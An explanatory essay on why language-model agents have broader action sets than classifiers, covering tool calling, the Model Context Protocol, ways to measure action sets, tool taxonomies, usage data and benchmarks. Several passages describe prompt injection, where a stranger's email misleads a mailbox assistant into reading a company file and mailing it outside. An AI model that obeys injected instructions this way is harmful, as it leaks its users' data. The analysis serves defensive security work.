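# Why language-model agents are given more actions than classifiers, and what follows for security

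## Classifiers, language models and agents

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, picks actions and other software carries them out. The actions may include searching a database, opening a web page, sending an email or running code. A classifier, an older and simpler kind of system, assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Companies now run both, often on the same data. An attacker who can feed misleading input to either one may cause it to produce a wrong output, and the harm depends on what the surrounding software allows that output to trigger.

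A company mailbox might have both a classifier and an agent. The classifier checks each incoming message for phishing, which is email that impersonates someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money, and returns one of two labels, deliver or quarantine. The agent, an assistant that sits behind the classifier, handles employees' requests about their mail. It can call six functions, known as tools: search_mail, read_mail, read_file, fetch_page, send_mail and delete_mail.

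### What a classifier computes

The phishing classifier turns each message into a number. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that outputs a value between 0 and 1, representing the probability that an email is spam. The developer then picks a threshold. At 0.5, messages that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the spam folder. At 0.95, only the message that scores 0.99 does. Raising the threshold keeps some legitimate mail out of the spam folder but lets more spam through, so the right setting depends on which mistake harms the company more.

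The classifier only outputs a number. An ordinary program compares that number with the threshold, attaches the label, and takes the action a person has configured for that label. In the company mailbox, the only rule is to quarantine messages that score above the threshold and deliver the rest.

Commercial filters are built the same way but have more labels. Microsoft's administrator guide to the Microsoft 365 filter lists five verdicts: spam, high-confidence spam, phishing, high-confidence phishing and bulk mail. For most of them, an administrator can choose the action, such as moving the message to the junk folder, redirecting it to another address, deleting it or quarantining it. Phishing goes to quarantine by default. "Delete" silently removes a message and its attachments, and the quarantine erases messages after 30 days at most, so a wrong label can make a company lose legitimate mail.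 But even "redirect" uses an address that an administrator entered in the settings beforehand, and nothing the sender writes in the message changes it.

The sender can try to change the label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, write it as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original input and δ the alteration. A robust model gives x′ and x the same output. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph that an image classifier labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly notice, the same classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters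 in the direction that reduces its error. The attacker finds δ with the same mathematics, but adjusts the input instead, in the direction that increases the error. Carlini counts over nine thousand papers on this problem in ten years, with very limited progress on defences. A phisher cannot change words by tiny amounts, as an attacker can with pixel values, but can swap words or add harmless sentences to try to bring the email's score below the threshold, which would let one bad message into the inbox.

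### How a language model produces text

A language model also outputs numbers, but many more of them. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes it as a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that could come next. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In the book's example, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The model computes P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. To generate any text, including a chatbot's replies, a program repeatedly draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

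A language model can also do the phishing classifier's job. A program can give the model an email followed by the words "Is this message phishing? Answer:" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the program uses only those two numbers, the language model is a classifier. A classifier and an agent therefore differ in how much of the model's output the surrounding program accepts and what the program does with it, not in the size or type of the model.

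A chatbot without tools falls between the two. It can produce any text, but a person has to act on it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, a September 2026 post by Rafael Granados, describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user becomes "its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. The model can't see what happened at each step and has to guess. Tools let the model take these steps without relying on the user to carry them out.

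### Tool calls and the agent loop

A tool call is a piece of model output that a program treats as a request to run a function. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts the division of labour bluntly in its developer documentation, Anthropic's *How tool use works*: "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer supplies a description of each tool, consisting of a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and the arguments it takes. These descriptions go into the model's input. The code behind the tool does not. For the mailbox assistant the descriptions amount to this:

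| Tool | What the model supplies | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| search_mail | search words | a list of matching messages |
| read_mail | a message number | the text of the message |
| read_file | a file name on the company drive | the contents of the file |
| fetch_page | a web address | the text of the page |
| send_mail | a recipient and a body | a confirmation |
| delete_mail | a message number | a confirmation |

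A model's output can mix prose with a tool call. In a sample response from Anthropic, the model writes a sentence about checking the weather in San Francisco and then a structured block with the tool name get_weather and two arguments, the city and the unit "celsius". The developer's program shows the sentence to the user, extracts the arguments from the block and runs the function.

One call seldom finishes a task, so the program goes round in a loop. Suppose an employee in purchasing types: "Has Hartmann confirmed Thursday's delivery? If so, let the warehouse know." The five steps that Anthropic gives for the loop then look like this:

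1. The program sends the model the employee's request and the six tool descriptions.
2. The model's output contains a call to search_mail with the words "Hartmann delivery". A status code on the output marks it as a request for a tool.
3. The program runs the search and gets back a list of two messages.
4. The program adds the call and the list to the text so far, and sends all of it to the model again.
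5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for as long as the output asks for a tool. On the next round the model calls read_mail on the newer message, and on the round after that send_mail, with the warehouse's address and a short note. The fourth output is a plain sentence to the employee, with no call in it, and the loop ends.

Nobody wrote this sequence down in advance. If Hartmann's message had proposed Friday, the model might have produced a question for the employee instead of calling send_mail. The model also generated the note's recipient and all of its text, whereas an administrator had to type the redirect address into Microsoft's filter. The program adds each result to the same running text as the employee's request, so a stranger's message can influence the next call. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in such messages, a technique called prompt injection.

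Between steps 2 and 3, the developer's program has received the call but has not yet run it, so it can check the arguments, refuse the call or ask the employee for approval. For a few tools, however, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the function on its own servers, sometimes several times in a row. The developer's program then usually receives the record of the calls only after they have finished, when it is too late to refuse them or ask for approval.

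### From plain text to a common protocol

Developers connected language models to other software before there was a standard way to do it. In a pattern called ReAct, the developer prompts the model to alternate between written reasoning and a line that names an action, and a program searches the text for that line. This fails when the model words the line in a way the program cannot parse.

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI gave all developers a more reliable way to connect its models to tools, having already released an early version of plugins for ChatGPT. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models trained further to detect when a request needs a function and to write the call in JSON, a common format for structured data. A request to email Anya about coffee next Friday becomes a call to send_email with a recipient and a body. The developer still writes the code that executes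 the function and passes the result back to the model. In a blog post of the same title that day, the programmer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of ReAct. OpenAI's announcement also pointed to a demonstration in which untrusted data in a tool's output led the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to rely on trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before the software sends an email, posts online or buys something.

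Function calling defined the format of a call, but developers still had to write separate code to connect each assistant to each mail server or company drive. Ten assistants and twenty business systems could need two hundred connectors. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic published a shared standard meant to end this duplication, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The owner of a system writes one MCP server, a small program that offers the system's functions as tools, and any assistant that follows the protocol can connect to it. The same ten assistants and twenty systems then need only thirty pieces of software, one for each assistant and each system. Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other products the same day.

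Competitors quickly adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* cites press reports of OpenAI's adoption in March 2025 and of Google's plans to follow in April. By March 2026, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, called MCP the predominant standard for agent tools. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by the protocol's lead maintainers, reports close to half a billion downloads a month for MCP's main software kits. In the version released in July 2026, each call also carries the tool's name in a header, so a company's network equipment can read the name and block the call without opening the rest of the request.

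The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and invoke them without a person selecting each one. It also states that a human "should" always be able to deny a call. In such documents, "should" marks a strong recommendation, so an assistant that asks nobody can still conform to the standard. The list of available tools may also change over time. If the company connects its mailbox assistant to a new server next month, the assistant will have more than six tools, even though nobody has retrained the model or changed the loop.

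### Textual errors and destructive actions

Three months after OpenAI introduced function calling, Xi and colleagues published their survey of agents built on language models. They wrote that the effect of an adversarial attack on a language model alone is "confined to textual errors", while the same kind of attack on agents "with a broader range of actions" could lead to "genuinely destructive actions" and substantial harm to society. They also noted that an attacker could manipulate the text, images or sound an agent takes in, or tamper with the instructions for using a tool.

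This is an early statement of a view that many people in the field now hold. Xi and colleagues argue from how agents work and ran no experiment to test the view, and their wording ("could potentially") is suitably careful. They compare agents with language models that have no tools, and leave out classifiers. A fooled phishing filter also acts, since it puts a message in the wrong place and under some settings destroys it. A contrast between text and actions is therefore too crude for the mailbox. The filter can only trigger one of the effects that an administrator attached to its labels, while the assistant's model fills in the recipient, the file name and the body itself.

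The passage concerns how much damage a successful attack can do, and does not claim that agents are easier to fool. An agent could be harder to attack than a classifier and still do more damage when an attack works. In the mailbox example, a phisher who gets past the filter has put one message in front of an employee, who may well ignore it. If the message also misleads the assistant, the phisher might obtain a file from the company drive, because the assistant can open it with read_file and send it to any address with send_mail.

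## What an action set is and how to compare two of them

A deployed system's action set is everything it can cause to happen with its tools and credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems). Many papers call this the "action space". For example, whether the mailbox assistant can send a company file to a stranger depends on its action set.

A classifier's action set is easy to write down. The classifier f gives each input x one of k labels, and fixed software g turns each label into an effect. Whatever x contains, the result is one of g(1), …, g(k), so the set has at most k members per input, and fewer if two labels lead to the same effect. For example, a mail filter with five verdicts has only two effects if the administrator sends mail with three of the verdicts to quarantine and the rest to the junk folder.

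An agent picks a sequence of calls. Each call is a pair (t, a), where t is one of its tools and a stands for the arguments that the model fills in. A call is permitted if the tool exists and the system behind it accepts the agent's credentials. Let s₀ be the state of the world at the start, including the mailbox, the company drive and other people's inboxes. The states within reach in n calls are then

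R(s₀, n) = { s : some sequence of at most n permitted calls leads from s₀ to s }

and the action set consists of the changes from s₀ to each of these states.

Nobody could list this set in full for a real company, but an analyst can put an upper bound on it. Miller and Shapiro explain how in *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but he gets its contents anyway if Alice, who does have permission, sends him copies. Security depends on the effects a program can cause, directly or through others. Whether Alice sends the copies depends on her behaviour, so an analyst who looks only at the permissions can answer either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". For example, the mailbox assistant cannot erase a file on the company drive, provided that nobody and nothing else deletes files on instructions received by email. It might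 send the payroll file to a competitor, because its tools allow it and the rest depends on what the model generates.

### Why the number of sequences misleads

The phishing classifier can cause two effects per message. The assistant has six tools, so if we look at tool names alone there are 6ⁿ sequences of n calls. For up to five calls the total is

1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 + 7,776 = 9,331

where the 1 stands for answering without any call. Arguments push the number up much further. If each tool took only 100 different arguments, there would be 600 possible calls and about 78 trillion sequences of exactly five. The real tools accept any file name, web address or message text.

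The ratio of 9,331 to two does not measure how much more dangerous the assistant is than the classifier, because it depends on the unit being counted. A classifier that sorts 14 messages can produce 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns of delivered and quarantined mail, which is more than the assistant's total for one request. Many of the assistant's sequences also have the same result. For example, it can delete five particular messages in 120 different orders, and every order leaves the same messages in the mailbox. Another 1,365 of the 9,331 sequences use only the four tools that read, and change neither the mail nor the drive.

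Harm is spread very unevenly over the rest. Most possible arguments name no existing file or mailbox, so the call returns an error. Most of the calls that do work are nearly harmless, such as sending a note to the warehouse. Counting tool names misses these differences, because read_file followed by send_mail is the same one of the 36 pairs whether the agent sends the warehouse its delivery schedule or sends a stranger the payroll file.

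Counting outcomes instead of sequences removes the duplicates. Empowerment, a measure from information theory, does roughly this. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information that the choice of action can carry into those readings. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) gives the simple case. If every sequence of actions leads to one definite state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent with five options at each step has 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, however few states they end in. By this measure, the phishing filter has log₂ 2 = 1 bit per message.

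Measuring empowerment through the agent's sensors is a problem for security. If send_mail returns the same confirmation whatever the message contained, and the assistant cannot see the recipient's inbox, then a harmless note and a leaked file count as the same outcome. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid this by defining the measure over the state of the environment. They tested it on a language-model agent moving around a grid of 25 squares. When immovable boxes shut the agent in, it could only move back and forth between two squares, and its empowerment was very low. Its empowerment was higher when there was a way out between the boxes, and higher still when the agent could push them.

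Counting outcomes gives each one the same weight. Economists met this problem when they tried to compare sets of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting the options is the only rule that satisfies three plausible axioms, but they called the rule naive. It is wrong for action sets because a system that can only quarantine a message would rank equal to one that can only wipe the company drive.

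One fix is to count near-duplicates as a single option. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) points out that a new left-wing party adds a lot to a choice between four similar right-wing parties and a centrist one, but very little if the first four were already left-wing. In the simplest version of the paper's approach, any two options are either similar or not, and a set's diversity is the smallest number of groups it can be split into so that all the options in each group are similar to one another. A thousand wordings of the note to the warehouse then count as one. For the assistant, someone might end up with four groups: nothing changes, a colleague gets a message, an outsider gets a message, or mail disappears. Four against two is a far more sensible comparison than 9,331 against two. But this grouping puts a thank-you note to a supplier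 in the same group as a leaked payroll file, unless whoever draws up the groups already takes harm into account. The paper says explicitly that its ranking concerns diversity, not desirability.

There is one comparison that needs no counting or weighting. If every effect in set A is also in set B, then B is at least as broad, and for any way h of scoring harm,

max h over A ≤ max h over B.

This rule applies when a company adds a seventh tool and keeps the other six. The worst possible effect can't become milder, but it can stay the same, for example if the new tool only looks up the weather. The rule doesn't settle the original comparison between the assistant and the filter, because neither set contains the other. The assistant has no tool for quarantining a message before an employee sees it, and the filter can't send anything. To compare them, we have to specify in what respect the assistant's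 set is broader.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

Published accounts often don't separate the action set from other properties of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses "authority" and "capabilities" as synonyms for action space, though it treats autonomy separately. (This is the January version. IMDA added new best practices and case studies on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).) *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) places agents on a single five-level scale of autonomy, with memory, planning and tool use added at higher levels. An agent that can move money but asks before every step is hard to place on such a scale, as is one that works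 unsupervised all night with only a calculator.

Capability is what the model could do with the tools it has. If the company replaces the assistant's model with a stronger one and keeps the same six tools and credentials, the same effects are within reach, but the new model may find sequences of actions that the old one would have missed. Song and colleagues' experiments show this gap between what is possible and what an agent achieves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods, the rules determine which arrangements are reachable, and with four disks there are 81. As the number of disks rose from three to five, the agents' measured influence fell further below the theoretical maximum, and their scores fell too. This measure of influence, "effective" empowerment, averages over the actions that the agent tends to choose, so it mixes capability with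 the action set. It suits Song and colleagues' aim of measuring how good agents are, but is less suited to security analysis, because an attacker may steer the agent towards actions that it would seldom choose by itself.

Authority here means what other systems will let the agent do because of its credentials. (Miller and Shapiro use the word more widely, for all the effects a program can cause.) If an administrator removes the assistant's access to the company drive, the model can still generate calls to read_file, but they all fail. This shrinks the action set even though the list of tools stays the same. The design of a tool affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, gives the copying program two file names, so the program must be able to open any file the user might name. In the second, `cat < foo.txt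 > bar.txt`, the command line opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs access only to those two files. The assistant's read_file takes a file name, as `cp` does, so the program behind it needs access to every file an employee might ask for.

Autonomy is how much the agent does without asking. As Stein points out, this depends on how someone has configured the system, not on its tools. Voice assistants such as Alexa ask the user for input at most steps, while a coding agent such as Claude Code can carry out many steps from one prompt, and its settings determine which steps need permission. IMDA describes four arrangements, from a person who approves every step to one who only looks at the records afterwards. If the company makes employees approve each outgoing message, it restricts how the assistant uses its action set but doesn't change the set, because the assistant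 can still send approved messages.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents separately on autonomy, goal complexity, generality, and efficacy, their term for the power to affect an environment. Efficacy depends heavily on an agent's tools and surroundings, so the same underlying model can have very different profiles in two deployments. A safety test of the model alone therefore doesn't measure how much damage a particular deployment could do.

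### Describing tools

In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), brought together about 140 experts to work out how to classify agents' tools. They came up with seven possible ways to sort them: by function, access, risk, reliability, form of input and output, ease of monitoring, or how much discretion the agent has in using them. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, develops two of these.

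The first sorts tools by function. Perception tools take in information, as a database query or a web search does. Reasoning tools help the model to work something out, for instance a calculator or a simulation. Action tools affect the environment directly, and they range from calendar entries and phone calls to running code and moving a robotic arm. The second classification looks at limits, and combines what the tool may change with whether its surroundings can be trusted:

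| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | looking up documents in a chosen collection | working in one application | a coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted environment | researching a question on the open web | using a browser | using a whole computer |

A write action is one that changes something. The mailbox assistant belongs in the same group as the browser agents because it handles text from strangers and its only write actions are send_mail and delete_mail.

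Stein adopted the division into perception, reasoning and action for the UK study of MCP tools, and added four more attributes. Generality separates narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools that open an unrestricted environment, such as a browser or a command line. Task domain is the kind of work a tool supports, which Stein uses to estimate the stakes. The last two attributes are geography, or where people use the tool, and whether an AI coding agent helped to write it. These help track how agents spread through an economy, but they don't describe what a single system can do, since send_mail has the same effects wherever people use it.

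The categories are harder to apply than they look. Stein had a language model label the tools and checked samples against human judgement. People agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7 (a statistic on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed 72% of the time on whether a tool was narrow or general purpose, with a kappa of only 0.3. The general-purpose category is also easy to confuse with exposure to untrusted text. Being able to do many things is different from reading text written by many strangers, though most browsers do both. Stein's examples of general-purpose tools are deep research, browser use and computer use, which are also the three entries in the untrusted row of NIST's table.

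Stein's measure of stakes is indirect too. It relies on a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or money. Each tool gets the score, from 0 to 100, of the occupation it supports, and anything above 75 counts as high stakes. But Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually do the less critical parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images rather than authorise prescriptions. For a single deployment, it makes more sense to look at the effects themselves, including whether anyone can undo them, a distinction Stein wants future studies to draw. For example, IMDA notes that an agent's meeting bookings are easier to reverse than its emails to people outside the organisation.

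### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank connects a fraud classifier directly to its account system. The label "fraud" freezes the account and the label "genuine" leaves it alone. This action set has two members, just like the phishing filter's, and no input can make the system transfer money or open a file. The stakes are still high despite the small action set, because a frozen account can stop a family from paying its rent. If the classifier wrongly labels 1% of a million accounts as fraud, ten thousand customers lose access to their money. In the table where Su and colleagues compare types of AI, traditional systems have only "passive outputs". That is true if a person reads the label before anything happens, but here the label itself freezes the account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a better line, between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions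 worth millions. Their scheme still doesn't quite fit the bank, because it sorts environments into simulated, physical, and "mediated", where people must turn the output into action, and a bank's ledger is none of these.

Suppose a language model does the phishing classifier's job by answering "yes" or "no". The size of its action set depends on how many different effects the surrounding program allows. If the program only compares the probabilities of the two answers, the set has two members, even if a much stronger model replaces this one. If the program reads the model's text instead, the company has to decide what happens to any other output. If "maybe" sends the message to an administrator, there are three effects. If the program also pastes the model's explanation into an automatic reply to the sender, the model is writing text to outsiders, and its action set is no longer small.

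An agent with read-only tools can still cause harm, though it looks harmless by most of these measures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give observation-only systems an efficacy of zero in every environment, and add that their empowerment approaches zero because they can't modify anything. That is true if empowerment means control over the state of the world, as in Song and colleagues' version. But the older definition concerns control over what the agent's sensors register later, and an agent that can open any one of a thousand files has about ten bits of that control. A score of zero also leaves out the agent's final answer, which an employee may act on. And "reading" sometimes sends information out, because fetch_page has to transmit the web address that the model wrote. The breadth of this agent's action set depends on which tools only read and which also act, so a deployer has to check what each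 tool does instead of trusting its name.

The last case is an agent with one tool, a command line. By the method that gave 9,331 for the mailbox assistant, this agent has six sequences of up to five calls, including the empty one. But that count leaves out the argument, which can be any command the model can write, and one command can search a drive, delete a directory or install a program that adds further tools. NIST calls code execution "plausibly unlimited" unless the deployer constrains it. Capability matters more here than it did for the mailbox, because each effect requires a program that produces it, and a stronger model can write more such programs. The outcome is also harder to predict from the permissions when a program can change them as it runs. Miller and Shapiro note that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for such changes under which no procedure can always determine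 whether a program will ever gain a given right. However, researchers have shown that at least three protection systems avoid this problem.

The command line is the most general tool an agent can have, so the number of tools doesn't show how general an action set is. The agent's authority limits what it can do with the command line. On an isolated machine with no company data and no network connection, it can do little beyond wrecking that machine, while on an administrator's laptop it can use the same tool to reach every system the administrator can.

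## Why agents are given broad action sets

Browsers, command lines and other general-purpose tools make up 14% of the tools that developers publish for agents, but 45% of downloads. These figures come from Stein's census of 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers from November 2024 to February 2026. Over those 16 months, the share of downloads that went to action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65%. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

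General-purpose tools account for much of this rise. The first popular action tools each worked with one application, such as a calendar. Developers then turned to tools that can click through any website or control a whole computer. By Stein's count, 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act, while 95% of the perception tools that developers downloaded worked only in a constrained environment, such as one company's data service.

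Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Figures exist for 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations, not calls. A developer who tries a browser tool once can add as much to the total as one whose agent uses it all day. The figures leave out connectors that come with a chatbot and servers that run remotely. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a server with 20 tools counts as 20 uses. Software and IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The shift towards action tools is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages may not apply to other settings, such as a hospital or a law firm.

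*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes a larger collection of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers. The company's researchers gathered it from seven public directories in May 2026. It measures the supply of tools rather than their use, and it leaves out tools that companies build for their own systems and never publish.

### What agents do with their tools

Records of tool calls suggest much less risky use than the download figures do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain steps, and 73% appeared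 to have a person involved in some way.

The 73% figure is an upper bound. The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The sample also covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a test, so some of the riskiest calls may have been security exercises.

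Two companies that connect agents to workplace software have published figures on their own traffic. Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026) reports that in the week to 18 November, 93% of agents' actions were reads, 2.6% were creations, 2.6% were updates and 2.0% were deletions. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, reports that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP server are writes. The server handles more than five million calls every working day, and 44% of its users are not on software teams. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that agents are busy, and neither sampled agents in general.

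Action tools account for 65% of downloads, but writes make up 7% of actions at one company and about a third of calls at another. This is partly because agents read many times for each change they make. Composio counts 44 reads per write in email, 108 in calendars and only 1.8 in customer support. Two of the mailbox assistant's six tools, or a third, are action tools, but at Composio's ratio for email, only about 2% of its calls would change anything. Stein's method would count send_mail and search_mail equally, however often the assistant used each.

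An "action tool" also differs from a "write" because the first term describes what a tool can do, while the second describes what happened on a particular call. A command line is an action tool, but an agent may use it mainly to list and search files. An agent may also click a link with a browser tool just to read the next page. These calls use action tools without changing anything that matters.

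Finally, the two companies' customers do different work. Communication apps make up more than 40% of Composio's volume, while agents connected to Atlassian often create and update work items. This doesn't explain the whole difference, since Composio's ratio for code and issue tracking is six reads per write, or 14% writes. Some of the rest may come from counting, because Composio counts every request to an app and a single tool call can need several.

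Even when writes are a small share of calls, there can be many of them. At Atlassian alone, nearly a third of the five million calls made each working day are writes, which is roughly 1.6 million changes. The mailbox assistant also keeps send_mail in its action set even if it uses it only once a week.

### A new action needs only a description

Deployers mainly want agents to save labour. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the practitioners with deployed agents, 80% cited higher productivity as a reason for building them, 72% cited fewer hours of human work, and only 12% cited lower risk. Among those who had compared an agent with ordinary software or human work for the same job, 83% preferred the agent. An assistant that drafts an email and leaves the employee to send it saves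 less time than one that also sends it, so deployers usually face some pressure to add the next action.

Adding an action to an agent takes little work. If a company wants its mailbox assistant to book meetings, a developer writes a create_event function and a sentence or two describing it, and the same model can call it on the next request. Adding a label such as "invoice fraud" to the company's phishing classifier takes more work. The company has to collect emails, have people mark the fraudulent ones, retrain the model and pick a threshold for the label.

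The interviews support this account. Fourteen of the 20 teams used a vendor's model without further training. Teams told Pan and colleagues that training took substantial effort and that they had to repeat it when the vendor released a new version. They could change a prompt or a tool description much faster.

But any language model has this advantage, whether or not it is an agent. A company that uses a language model as its phishing classifier can also add "invoice fraud" by describing it in the prompt, and the model still can't send anything. The comparison with retraining is also partly unfair to the old classifier, which needs retraining only to recognise something new. An administrator can change the action for an existing label in the settings.

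Developers who add a tool by describing it still need labelled examples to test whether the agent uses it correctly. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, some in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling test data. Fifteen had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, expert review or comparisons between versions in live use. The description may also lack detail that the agent needs. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that accuracy in internal tests rose from 72% to 90% when developers added sample calls to the descriptions of complicated tools. Adding an action takes little work partly because many deployers postpone testing it or leave the testing to their users.

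### Nobody can list every task in advance

A classifier suits a job whose possible answers can all be listed. An employee may ask the mailbox assistant for almost anything, and the developer doesn't know beforehand which steps the request will need. Cohere's collection suggests that single tools seldom cover a whole task. The researchers matched each tool with the closest task in a US government database of occupations and asked a language model whether the tool did the whole task. By the model's judgment, only 2.6% did. When Cohere grouped the rest into 1,136 categories of work, 693 were fragments of familiar tasks. A developer who wants an agent to finish a whole task will therefore often have to give it several tools and guess which ones it needs.

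Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, measured what happens when the guess is wrong. They gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow (where the researchers work), GitLab and ERPNext. Some agents had a fixed list of tools from a popular MCP server for each platform. Others had a command line and a file system, and could write code to send any request that the platform's API accepted. Both kinds ran on the same four models.

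On ServiceNow, agents with a fixed list of 83 tools completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents with a command line completed between 74% and 79%. When the task was to order an iPad Pro, the agent with the fixed list found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed. The command-line agent sent several badly formed requests and tried some addresses that didn't exist, but it learned from the error messages and placed the order.

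The number of tools didn't determine the result. GitLab's list had 81 tools, almost as many as ServiceNow's, and agents using it completed 45% to 49% of the tasks. ERPNext had only seven tools, but they could create, read, update or delete any type of record, so they covered more of the unexpected requests than ServiceNow's 83 specialised tools. On ERPNext, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55.6% of tasks with the fixed list and 67.6% with the command line, a much smaller gap than on ServiceNow.

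These lists came from existing open-source servers, and Bechard and colleagues deliberately didn't improve them. A company could add an ordering tool in an afternoon. The test therefore shows how poor ready-made lists can be, but it is weaker evidence of what a careful developer could achieve. Many jobs are also more predictable than an employee's requests. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had set out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One healthcare agent, for example, always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The deployer of such an agent can list most of its actions in advance.

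### One general-purpose tool can replace many narrow ones

Developers who can't predict which actions an agent will need can give it a tool that runs code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. In their system, CodeAct, every action is a piece of Python code. If the task is to check sixty suppliers' messages for a delivery date, an agent that makes structured tool calls has to request each message separately, while a CodeAct agent can write a loop that opens all sixty. The CodeAct agent can also store results for later, use existing Python packages instead of hand-built tools, and correct its code after an error message.

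Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks when it wrote its actions as code, compared with 53.7% as text and 52.4% as JSON. It also needed about two fewer rounds per task with code. The weaker models of the time gained little, and the best open-source model solved only 13.4% of the tasks with code. They concluded that the advantage of code grew with the model's ability.

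Later results mostly agree. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of calling tools on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Eleven did at least as well with code as with JSON. Switching from JSON to code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 72.2% to 82.8%. The older GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0% because it wrote the characters for a line break instead of starting a new line, and its programs failed to run. The tools in this test were stand-ins that recorded the model's arguments and contacted no real service, so the scores measure whether a model makes the right calls, not whether it finishes a job.

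Neither experiment separates two things that code gives an agent. One is a convenient way to combine calls, and the other is access to actions that nobody put on a list. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, came close to separating them. They tested two models on TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company and has 174 tasks, and on APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. Some agents called tools from a fixed list one at a time. Others wrote programs that could call only the tools on that list. A third group had a command line, where they could run any command. The average scores, in per cent, were:

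| What the agent could use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, one call at a time | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Fixed list, called from a program | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Command line only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Command line and fixed list | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |

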